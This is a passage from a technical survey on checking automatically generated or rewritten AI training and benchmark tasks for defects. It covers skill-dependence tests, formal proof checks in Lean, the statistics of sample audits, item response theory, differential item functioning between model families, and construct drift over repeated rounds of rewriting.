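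If a task requires something, solvers should do worse without it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this an acceptance test in *SKT*. They generate tasks that train models to use Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that a model can load when needed. Each task comes with one to three of these packages and must pass three gates in order.

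The first gate uses fixed rules. It confirms that the task is complete and that the reference solution, run in a clean workspace, gets full marks from the verifier. It also checks for answers or rules copied word for word into the material the solver can see.

At the second gate, a language model reviews whether the instruction names the required output and its location, whether the necessary information is available, and whether anything outside the skill packages gives away the answer or the rules that the packages supply. Then comes the test of dependence. A solver attempts the task once with the packages and once without them, while everything else stays the same. If $r^+$ is the score with the packages and $r^-$ the score without them, the task passes only if

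$$r^+ > r^-.$$

The third gate screens out easy tasks. A solver attempts each task five times with the packages available, and the task goes back for repair if three or more attempts get full marks. A task can pass this gate even if no attempt succeeds.

After any repair, the task starts again at the first gate, because a change can invalidate earlier evidence. For the same reason, every rewrite in a training loop needs its own checks, even if the seed task passed them.

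The test of dependence looks directly at what a task requires, but one attempt in each condition is a small sample. Suppose the packages make no difference and the solver succeeds half the time either way. It will succeed with them and fail without them in 25% of cases, and the task will pass. If each repair leaves the task equally independent of its packages, three tries give it a 58% chance of passing at least once. More attempts and a minimum gap make the test much sharper:

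| Rule | Accepts a task that does not need the packages (50% success either way) | Accepts a task that does (80% success with them, 20% without) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, any improvement | 25% | 64% |
| Eight attempts each, at least four more successes with the packages | 4% | 80% |

The stricter rule takes 16 rollouts instead of two. It still tests the packages only together, and 62% of the accepted tasks have two or three packages, so a task can be accepted even if only one of its packages is useful. Tan and colleagues address this at the next stage, when they collect successful attempts to train on. A model reads each transcript and checks that every package was open before the step it should guide, changed a concrete decision, and was applied correctly.

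A drop in success shows that the solver needed something in the packages, which could be a method or an arbitrary convention. If a package only specified the date order in the ambiguous shop task, the task would usually pass the stricter rule. That suits SKT, where the intended skill is finding and following written guidance, but it would not be suitable if the intended skill were data analysis.

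Most constructs don't depend on a package that a designer could remove. A designer can't switch off a policy's debugging ability for one rollout, but can remove the information it uses. In the shop task, the designer could delete every sale except the largest one on each day. If the policy still finds the right date, it did not need the daily totals, and the new sales figures have created a shortcut.

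The designer can also make the opposite change and give the policy a table of correct daily totals, so that it no longer has to do the intended analysis. Success should then rise to nearly 100% in a sound task, but it stays at 50% in the version with the ambiguous date format, because the remaining difficulty is unrelated to analysis. Eight rollouts with the table would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, even though their original pass rates are the same.

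Tan and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on data from a similar pipeline that had no verification or repair. The model's average scores fell on all four benchmarks. Training on the verified data raised all four, and the gaps between the two versions were 12 to 25 points. This is good evidence that the checks help as a whole, but it does not show how much the test of dependence contributed, because the unverified version also lacked the other task checks and the filter on transcripts. Training a model to imitate transcripts of failed attempts may make it worse even if the tasks are sound.

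Withholding the skill packages can also test a trained model. On two benchmarks, training on the verified data raised scores by 9 to 19 points when the model had the packages, but by only 1 to 6 points when it did not. This means the model mostly learned to use the packages, as intended.

### Proving the answer

In mathematics, a program can verify the answer key. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to rewrite problems from the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH so that models could not answer them from memory. MATH has five levels, from basic high-school exercises to olympiad problems.

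A language model first rewrites the problem, with instructions to change the numbers, wording and story but keep the method, difficulty and type of answer. It then checks the rewrite for ambiguity and contradictions. A second model translates the rewrite into a Lean statement. The first model checks three times whether the statement matches the rewrite, and must answer "consistent" each time. A third model then has three attempts to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the pipeline copies the answer from its text without further calculation and checks that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

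Zhou and colleagues compared the results with those of three earlier methods. Auto-Dataset writes questions similar to the original. ITD rewords a problem but keeps the calculation. VarBench turns a problem into a template, with a program that computes the answer for new numbers.

| Method | Correct answers, MATH | Correct answers, GSM8K | Problems with a rewrite, MATH | Problems with a rewrite, GSM8K |
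|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 80.0% | 87.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ITD | 81.2% | 89.1% | 100% | 100% |
| VarBench | 87.4% | 95.1% | 58.8% | 99.6% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 59.2% | 88.3% |

On MATH, between one in eight and one in five of the reference answers from the earlier methods were wrong. RePro's score is perfect partly by definition, because it discards whatever it cannot prove. As an independent check, human auditors reviewed 600 of its rewrites without seeing the proofs or the pipeline's verdicts, and found no unclear or impossible problems and no wrong answers.

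This filter removes hard problems more often than easy ones. RePro kept a rewrite for 92% of the problems at the easiest level of MATH, then 76%, 74%, 57% and 34% at the successively harder levels. In a trial on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder American competition, it kept none. If a task set starts with equal numbers of problems at each level of MATH, filtering at these rates shrinks the hardest level from 20% of the set to 10% and raises the easiest to 28%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their benchmark by sampling until they had about 200 problems per level. Even then, each level contains only problems that a small proving model could handle. In a loop meant to produce harder tasks, a filter like this causes construct underrepresentation because it removes more of the tasks the loop is meant to add.

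A rejection is also weak evidence that the problem itself is faulty. Giving the prover one attempt instead of three would have lowered the yield on MATH from 59% to 50%. With a different prover, more than 94% of the failed proofs were corrupted by stray marker text in the output. These yields come from provers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger provers should raise them. Until then, a designer can send unproved problems to a human reviewer instead of dropping them.

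The guarantee covers only the Lean statement, not the English wording. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a generated problem that begins "A week has 8 days" and asks how many hours there are in a week. Lean would accept a proof that 8 × 24 = 192, so the language model that screens the wording has to catch the error. A model also judges whether the wording matches the Lean statement. It gives three verdicts, but they are not independent, because the same model answers the same question each time with most of the randomness in its output removed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step screens for mismatches but does not prove that the wording and the Lean statement match.

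The model that makes this comparison is not given the seed problem, so it cannot detect construct drift. In one seed problem, two quadratics "differ only in their constant term", and the solver has to work out that the other coefficients are equal. The rewrite states that they are equal, so the solver does the same algebra but no longer has to interpret the condition. Both answers are correct, and Lean would accept a proof of either.

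Difficulty can change as well. One small model, Qwen2-1.5B, lost 21 percentage points on the rewritten problems at the easiest level, while some other models improved at some levels. The average loss had almost no correlation with changes in length, wording or the size of the numbers (all within 0.04 of zero), and only a weak one with the length of the rewritten problem's solution (0.17). Measuring how similar a rewrite's text is to its seed would therefore give almost no indication of whether the problem had become harder.

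### What an audit of a sample supports

A person who reads the seed, the rewrite, the verifier and a few transcripts can in principle find any of these defects. In QUEST, however, a single task could have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and auditing one could take over an hour. Designers therefore audit a sample.

If a share $d$ of the tasks is defective, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no defect is $(1-d)^n$. The highest defect rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

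$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 tasks the limit is 2.95%. A clean audit of 100 tasks thus supports the claim that fewer than about 3% are defective, which in a set of 10,000 still allows nearly 300 bad tasks. A clean sample of 30 supports only a limit of 9.5%, and getting below 1% takes about 300 tasks. The same approach gives limits for audits that did find defects:

| Audited tasks | Sample | Defective | Upper limit on the defect rate, 95% confidence |
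|---|---|---|---|
| RePro, retained rewrites | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Code2Math, rewrites that two model checks accepted | 127 | 1 | 3.7% |
| QUEST, final tasks with checkable answers | 100 | 4 | 8.9% |
| QUEST, grading scripts with errors in the criteria, earlier sample | 50 | 6 | 22% |
| Firefly, questions that the judge accepted | 50 | 11 | 34% |

The rows show that defect rates vary widely among tasks that have already passed automatic checks. They can't be used to rank the systems, because the auditors applied different criteria.

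Code2Math, by Guo and colleagues, is the best evidence here for automatic rewriting of demanding problems. A mathematics postgraduate led an audit that confirmed 126 of 127 problems as valid. A postdoctoral mathematician also reviewed 35 problems rewritten from olympiad problems and found 34 of them harder in the intended way. However, the auditors co-wrote the paper, and the result depends on strong filters. Five versions of the system, each with a different underlying model, accepted 477 problems in total. GPT-5.2, used as an outside judge, declined to certify 45 of these, and the 127 audited problems came from those it approved. The system also failed an average of 1.6 to 6.6 times per accepted problem, depending on the model.

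The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every defect they see. If they notice only half, the limit for a clean sample of 100 doubles to about 6%. A designer can estimate the share they notice by planting known defects in the sample, such as a task with an unstated date format, and counting how many the auditors find. The limit also applies only to the kinds of defect the auditors check for. The audits in the table covered clarity, correct answers, faithful grading and similar qualities, but not whether a rewrite still required the same skill as its seed, so even the clean result for RePro sets no limit on construct drift.

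An audit's results also apply only to the set of tasks it sampled. Xie and colleagues audited tasks that a teacher model had completed successfully, which they used for imitation training. They reserved another 864 tasks, which the teacher never completed, for training the policy by reinforcement learning. They attribute the low defect rate in their final audit partly to removing tasks that the teacher failed, so the reserved tasks probably contain more defects than the audited ones.

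Small groups within a sample need to be assessed separately. If the rewriter made only 10 of 100 audited tasks harder, finding no defects in those 10 is still consistent with a defect rate of up to 26% among harder rewrites. A loop that changes its tasks every round also needs a new sample each round, because quality can decline from round to round, as it did in R-Zero.

### Checks against defects

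| Check, roughly in order of cost | Broken or unsolvable task | Verifier accepts wrong work | Unstated requirement | Wrong answer key | Shortcut around the skill | Construct drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Yes | No | No | Only if the solution disagrees with the key | No | No |
| Run an empty solution | No | Only if it accepts no work at all | No | No | No | No |
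| Run incomplete or wrong solutions | No | Yes, for the errors tried | No | No | Only if someone thinks of the shortcut | No |
| Match tests and instruction both ways | Sometimes | Yes, if a requirement has no test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compare with the seed and its specification | No | No | If a fixed feature changed | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the specification names the skill |
| Withhold the intended information | No | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
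| Supply the result of the intended step | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the new difficulty lies elsewhere |
| Prove the answer formally | Contradictory problems, sometimes | No | No | Yes, if the formal statement matches the wording | No | No |
| Human audit of a sample | Estimates the rate | Estimates the rate | Estimates the rate | Estimates the rate | Estimates the rate | Only if auditors compare the rewrite with the seed |

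## Using response statistics to find tasks that measure something else

Comparing the results of several solvers (models together with their tools) can reveal faults that are hard to see in a task's text and files. If a task requires the intended skill, solvers with more of that skill should pass it more often. When strong and weak solvers pass a rewritten task equally often, or solvers of equal ability get very different results on it, something other than the intended skill probably determines which solvers pass.

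### Four properties of a task

The Rasch model describes a task by its difficulty alone. A fuller model from item response theory uses four parameters:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$, discrimination | How steeply the chance of success rises with ability $\theta$ |
| $b$, difficulty | The ability at which the chance is halfway between floor and ceiling |
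| $c$, floor | The chance of success for a solver with very little ability |
| $d$, ceiling | The chance of success for a solver with very great ability |

With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this becomes the two-parameter model. If every task also has a discrimination of 1, it becomes the Rasch model.

For a training task, if the fraction in the formula is the chance of doing the intended work correctly, the ceiling is the chance that the verifier accepts correct work, and the floor is the chance that it accepts incorrect work. A task with two readings, such as the one with the ambiguous date format, has a ceiling of 0.5.

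Psychometricians introduced the floor for multiple-choice questions, which people can guess. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) shows that a floor also arises when test-takers may use AI. A software tool that does the intended work for an agent would also create one.

### When a pass rate of 50% is informative

An item's information measures how precisely a result on it locates the solver's ability. For a pass-or-fail item, it equals the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the result. In the two-parameter model the slope is $aP(1-P)$ and the variance is $P(1-P)$, so

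$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P).$$

Among items with the same discrimination, information is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. Items with different discriminations can rank quite differently:

| Discrimination | Pass rate | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fits the Rasch model to results from four benchmarks of coding agents. It suggests choosing reinforcement learning tasks whose predicted chance of success is neither too low nor too high. In the Rasch model, every task has the same discrimination, so the most informative tasks are always those whose predicted chance of success is nearest 50%.

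Real tasks differ in discrimination. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues from open-source projects. The two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model on the 473 tasks that some but not all agents had solved. The ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995, so the Rasch model is good enough for ranking agents. It is much less suitable for judging a single task, because it cannot represent a task on which ability makes little difference to the result.

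The two-readings task shows how large the difference can be. In this example, it and a sound task both have discrimination 1.5, but the sound task has difficulty 0, while the two-readings task is easy, with difficulty −3 and a ceiling of 0.5. A policy with an ability of 0 passes each about half the time, so its reward has about the same variance on both. But at that ability the sound task has an information of 0.56, about 2,000 times that of the two-readings task. The policy can already do almost all of the intended work in the two-readings task, so its results there depend on which reading it picks.

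### Comparing solvers of different ability

Distinguishing the two tasks requires pass rates from a second solver as well as the first policy. The third task in the table is a yes-or-no question far too hard for any of the solvers, with a difficulty of 5 and a floor of 0.5.

| Task | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Two readings | 41% | 49% | 50% |
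| Very hard yes-or-no question | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Suppose a loop accepts a rewrite because the policy, with an ability of 0, passes it half the time. The designer then runs a stronger solver, with an ability of 2, on the rewrite eight times and flags it if that solver passes six times or fewer. This rule flags 96% of tasks with two readings and 5% of sound ones.

If no stronger solver is available, a weaker one can help. A solver with an ability of −2 should rarely pass the sound task. Flagging a rewrite when this solver passes at least two of eight attempts catches 90% of two-readings tasks, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. An early saved version of the policy could serve as this solver with little extra work.

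The designer first has to know the solvers' abilities, and can estimate them from results on seed tasks without needing many attempts. Bulut replayed SWE-bench Verified as an adaptive test, which picks each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability. After 25 tasks, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those estimated from all 500 tasks, compared with 0.95 for 25 tasks chosen at random.

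These error rates assume that each solver picks a reading at random. If the verifier expects the day first, a stronger solver that always writes dates that way would pass every time, and the ambiguous task would look sound. One that always writes the month first would fail every time. Using several solvers that default to different readings is therefore safer than using one.

### Testing for a ceiling

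Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the four-parameter model to find benchmark items with wrong reference answers. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks contain factual multiple-choice questions, and in others the model picks the best of several responses. To keep the models reasonably distinct, they left out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another's.

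They first removed 1,822 items on which the models' leading answer was tied or invalid, or on which all the generative models agreed. Next they estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items whose results roughly followed the models' overall ranking. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted all 19,164 remaining items separately.

The fitted ceiling alone was a poor basis for ranking suspicious items. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, which left no way to order them, and a fit could settle on a misleading value. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the fits:

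$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. Stronger models become more likely to match the reference answer when the curve's ceiling is 1, and less likely when it is 0. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better, as it would if the reference answer were wrong.

The score was positive for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had a wrong reference answer. Simpler ways of ranking the items came close:

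| Basis for ranking items | Wrong reference answers in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling comparison | 95.0% |
| How many of the ten strongest models miss the reference answer | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with results on the other items | 88.0% |
| Low fitted ceiling | 87.0% |
| How many of all the models miss the reference answer | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 72.5% |

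Most of the evidence comes from what the strongest models do. With a small group of solvers, the elaborate test has no advantage over counting their failures. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models and checked the top 100 items:

| Models | Forced-ceiling comparison | Failures of the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
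| 7 | 71% | 75% |

The percentages in the second column look slightly better than they should, because they use the models' ranking from the full group of 114. In the last row, that column simply counts the failures of all seven.

All these percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Land and Bikel had it read arguments from models on both sides and then decide whether each reference answer was right. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, and the test flags reference answers that strong models reject, so the judge and the test are not independent. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 left the ranking almost unchanged, but strong models may still share mistakes. If they all choose the same wrong answer, both the test and the judge will mark a correct reference answer as an error. People who reviewed the top items found that GPT-5.4 recognised many errors but sometimes endorsed a reference answer when the question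 had no single best answer.

The test flagged 21% of the 112 items in a subset where programs had decided which response followed a precise formatting instruction, but less than 1% of the school mathematics questions. Land and Bikel found that mechanical rules often favored a response that literally met a requirement over a better one, which matters to anyone writing verifiers.

In a rewriting loop, the forced-ceiling test would find wrong answer keys more readily than tasks with two readings. If every solver passes a task half the time, a curve that rises to 1 and a curve that falls to 0 can both fit the results, provided each stays near one half until past the strongest solver's ability. The task's score is then close to zero, whereas a sound task with a steep curve has a clearly negative score. A designer should therefore also read the tasks with scores near zero, because ability makes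 little difference to success on them.

### Why a low ceiling may mean a hard task

The ceiling is the success rate of a solver with unlimited ability, but it has to be estimated from the solvers available. A solver with an ability of 2 has about a 1% chance of passing a sound task with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 5, and about the same chance of passing an easy task whose verifier rejects 99% of correct work. Only results from a much stronger solver could distinguish the two tasks, because its success rate would be higher on the first but still about 1% on the second.

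Multiple-choice questions can produce a falling curve, with stronger models doing worse, even when the answer key is right. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked, and Land and Bikel assumed that its answers were right. The test still flagged 6 of its 165 questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong option. Suppose weak models have a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and a trap in the question lowers strong models' chance to 5%. A model strong enough to avoid the trap would succeed, but until such a model attempts the question, the responses look the same as those to a question with a wrong key.

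In a loop, the minimum pass rate removes most tasks that defeat every solver. But it would keep the very hard yes-or-no question, because guessing gives a pass rate of 50%. That question's results look almost the same as those of a task with two readings, but the solvers' transcripts differ. Solvers analyze the two-readings task correctly and then answer in different formats, whereas on the yes-or-no question their analysis fails and they guess.

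### Correlation with the rest of the set

The item-rest correlation is a simpler statistic that needs no fitted curves. It correlates the solvers' results on one task with their average results on the other tasks in the set. The average excludes the task itself because any task correlates with an average that includes it.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if a single ability determines success and the Rasch model holds, results on any two questions should have a correlation of at least zero. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average correlation with the other questions, and experts read the 50 with the lowest averages in each. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 84% of the questions the experts read had flaws.

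One flawed question asked how much a shopper paid for popsicles and ice cream. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it marked models wrong for writing amounts the way the question did. Another flawed prompt, from a safety test, used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a character based on a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

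The correlation between success and ability depends on how many attempts each solver makes. Suppose five solvers have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With one attempt per solver, the expected correlation is 0.69 for the sound task and 0.06 for the two-readings task. With exact pass rates from a huge number of rollouts, the correlation for the two-readings task is 0.84. Its pass rate rises only from 41% to 50%, but it rises steadily with ability. The correlation does not depend on the size of that rise, so a designer with many rollouts should look at the size directly.

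A high correlation also does not rule out construct drift. Truong and colleagues show that when success depends on several abilities, two items still tend to correlate positively if solvers who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others and each ability helps. In the debugging task whose rewrite depends on an undocumented tax rule, models that debug well usually know more about tax, so strong solvers pass the rewrite more often and its curve looks normal. To find the drift, a designer needs solvers that debug equally well but differ in their knowledge of tax.

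### Solvers of equal ability with different results

Educational testers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which is a difference in success on an item between groups of equal ability. They might compare boys and girls with the same total score. In a rewriting loop, the groups can be model families or sets of tools.

Suppose two model families do equally well on the original data-analysis tasks. The rewriter then changes the date format in one of them:

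| | Seed task | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 80% | 70% |
| Family B | 80% | 30% |
| Both together | 80% | 50% |

The combined pass rate falls to exactly 50%, as a designer would hope. But the families now differ by 1.7 units on the ability scale, although the original tasks show no sign of a difference in data analysis. The gap may arise because family B usually writes the month first. The comparison with the seed matters because the rewriter can't have caused a gap that was already there.

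Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured DIF among five model families on five benchmarks. Their model adds three quantities to give the log-odds of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability term} + \text{easiness of the item} + \text{effect of the family on this item}$$

The ability term allows for many separate abilities, and the analysis estimates it without knowing which family a model belongs to. The third quantity is the DIF. Items with strong DIF would distort the ability estimate, so Zheng and Yang repeated the process three times, each time estimating ability from the half of the items with the least DIF. In a loop, the equivalent is to match solvers on original tasks that show little DIF between groups.

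They then checked whether the effects were real by splitting the models' owners into two halves and repeating the analysis in each. The family effects in the two halves correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Of the items with the strongest DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The effects recur in models from different owners, but a single analysis also flags many items by chance.

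Response statistics can flag an item for DIF without showing what caused it. Two language models compared the content of 250 pairs of high-DIF and ordinary items, without knowing which was which, and found no consistent difference. Zheng and Yang also warn that differences in ability that their model misses can look like DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which covers 42,180 items for American school tests, found that many words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the test was meant to include. A rewrite that favours one family may therefore be testing a part of the intended skill that this family is better at. To find out, the designer has to read the rewrite and compare it with the specification.

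Translation gives some idea of how often a new version of a task behaves differently from its original. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English benchmark items with their counterparts in other languages. It found that, after allowing for a general shift in difficulty, 48% of items in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general knowledge benchmark had changed significantly. Across both benchmarks, the change in the chance of success averaged about 22 percentage points. Because a loop deliberately changes difficulty, a shift in difficulty is a warning sign only when it is much larger for one group of solvers than for another of equal ability.

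Comparisons between sets of tools need similar care. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut used agents whose models and scaffolds appeared in several combinations to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. The shares were 81%, 14% and 5% on SWE-bench Verified, and 91%, 5% and 4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The pairing can still matter in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, against 38% or 39% in two others. Designers should therefore match complete agents (model plus scaffold) on the original tasks.

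Comparing the policy with other solvers may be the most useful check. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the flagged reference answers in benchmarks of preferred responses, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suggest that the model may have trained on data overlapping with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Training on a task with two readings would produce a similar gap, because the policy would learn the verifier's date format while other solvers that match it on the original tasks would stay near 50%.

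A designer can also create the groups. In the tax example, the same model can attempt the rewritten task with and without the tax rule in its instructions. Both groups then have the same debugging ability, so a large gap in success rates shows that success depends on knowing the rule.

### How many solvers, and how different

Most rewriting loops have far fewer solvers than these studies. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut cites their finding that 30 solvers are too few to recover item parameters well. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

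A handful of solvers provides too little data to fit four parameters to every rewrite. The designer can still estimate the solvers' abilities from many seed tasks, hold those estimates fixed, and check one property of each rewrite, such as whether a stronger solver passes it more often than the policy does.

Similar solvers add less evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of $n$ solvers on a task have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

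$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent solvers. Twenty solvers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth three. Saved versions of one policy are convenient because they differ in ability, but they probably share habits such as how they write dates.

Running one model many times doesn't reproduce the range of students' abilities either. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, collected 150 sets of answers from each of six models to 20 algebra questions and compared them with college students' answers. The students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 0.29 to 0.58 for simulated respondents from any one model. Mixing the models gave a spread closer to the students' but did not clearly improve the estimates of question difficulty. The correlation with difficulty estimates based on the students' answers was 0.75 for the mixture and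 0.83 for GPT-3.5 alone.

Liu and colleagues wanted models to stand in for students, which is unnecessary in a training loop. Related work shows that a question's difficulty depends heavily on who is answering it. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models' confidence in the correct answer with the results of human test-takers. On the set of questions where models and humans agreed best, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for ten-year-olds, a few models were more confident when the question was harder for people. Human difficulty ratings are therefore a poor guide to how hard a task will be for a policy.

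Models can also disagree about a single item. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) measured how each model spread its confidence over the options it did not choose, and found correlations near zero between models on the same question. To judge individual questions, Song and Park instead replaced the wrong options with unrelated city names and looked for failures that several models shared.

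The methods so far mostly summarise a solver by a single ability, which is only an approximation. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examined 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. If a designer matched those two on total scores, a sound logic task would appear to have DIF. Matching solvers on seed tasks for the same construct reduces this problem.

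No statistic based on disagreement can find an error that every solver shares. For example, in the version of the shop task that every solver can answer by looking for the largest single sale, none of them adds up the daily sales. Stronger solvers may still do better because they make fewer mistakes reading the file, so the curve looks normal, and no family stands out.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

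Ge and colleagues tested whether a task's content can replace some of these results. They had language models describe each task numerically, using its instruction, repository, reference solution and tests, and then predicted its difficulty from that description. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

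| What is new | Simple baseline | Prediction | Rasch model that has seen the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| A combination of a familiar model and scaffold | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.91 |

The method predicts well how a known model will do in a known scaffold, but it is much weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Rewrites probably fall between new tasks from a familiar benchmark and tasks from a new benchmark, depending on how far the rewriter departs from the seeds. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which rewrites to run first, but too rough to replace running them.

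Predicting difficulty could also help find unstated requirements. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions that used only the instruction scored 0.79, and adding the repository, solution and tests raised this to 0.85. Ge and colleagues can't tell whether these additions cause difficulty or only reveal it. Still, if a rewrite is predicted to be easy from its instruction but hard from its tests, someone should check whether the tests require something that the instruction leaves out.

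### Pooling rewrites of the same type

Running enough solvers and rollouts on every rewrite would be expensive. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 to run an agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or $0.70 to $1 per attempt. At that rate, twenty solvers with eight rollouts each would cost $112 to $160 per rewrite. A loop can instead combine results from all rewrites of the same type, such as those that add a file or reword the output format, using the rewriter's reports of which features it changed.

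Suppose the policy passes each of 50 reworded tasks about half the time, and a solver two units stronger attempts each one twice. Two attempts are too few to judge a single task, since the stronger solver passes a task with two readings both times in a quarter of cases. But over all 50 tasks, it should pass about 95 of 100 attempts if every task is sound, and about 86 if ten of them have two readings. If every task were sound, a total that low would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The designer then knows that this type of rewrite needs attention, but not which ten tasks are faulty.

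Pooling also makes comparisons between families more precise. With eight rollouts per family on one rewrite, the difference between two pass rates near 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so even a large gap may be chance. Averaging the difference over 50 rewrites reduces the standard error to 3.5 points, if the gap is similar on every task.

The average gap can hide gaps on individual tasks that go in opposite directions. If the rewriter's verifiers expect dates with the day first in half of the tasks and the month first in the other half, family A gains on some tasks and family B gains on others. The average gap is then near zero, but the gaps still vary more from task to task than chance would explain. A designer should therefore compare both the average gap and this variation with what chance would produce for the number of rollouts used.

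A type of change can also be too broad. "Makes the task harder" would include both sound and ambiguous changes, and a fault in a small share of the tasks would barely affect the total. Narrower types, such as "changes the date format" or "adds a condition on which sales count", contain fewer tasks, but faults in those tasks are more likely to share a cause. When a type stands out, the designer can read the transcripts of its failed attempts, starting with the strongest solver's, because those failures are the least likely to come from a lack of skill.

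## Following a set of tasks through many rounds of rewriting

When a loop runs for many rounds, an accepted rewrite usually becomes the source of the next rewrite. In RLAnything, for example, the accepted rewrite replaces the original in the task set. A seed task and its chain of rewrites form a lineage, in which each task is the parent of the next.

### How small changes add up

Suppose that 98% of rewrites keep their parent's construct, and that a lineage never regains a construct it has lost. The share of lineages that still have the seed's construct after $n$ rounds is then $0.98^n$, which is 74% after 15 rounds.

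| Rewrites that keep the construct, per round | Lineages that keep it through 5 rounds | Through 15 rounds | Last round in which at least 90% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 10 |
| 98% | 90% | 74% | 5 |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 1 |

A checker who compares each task only with its parent can miss drift in two ways. The checker may overlook a single rewrite that changes the skill being measured. The drifted task then becomes the standard for its descendants, so later comparisons won't reveal the change. Drift can also build up through rewrites that each change little. If each rewrite keeps 96% of the work that requires the intended skill and replaces the rest with something else, only 54% is left after 15 rounds. Comparing each task with the seed would show both kinds of drift.

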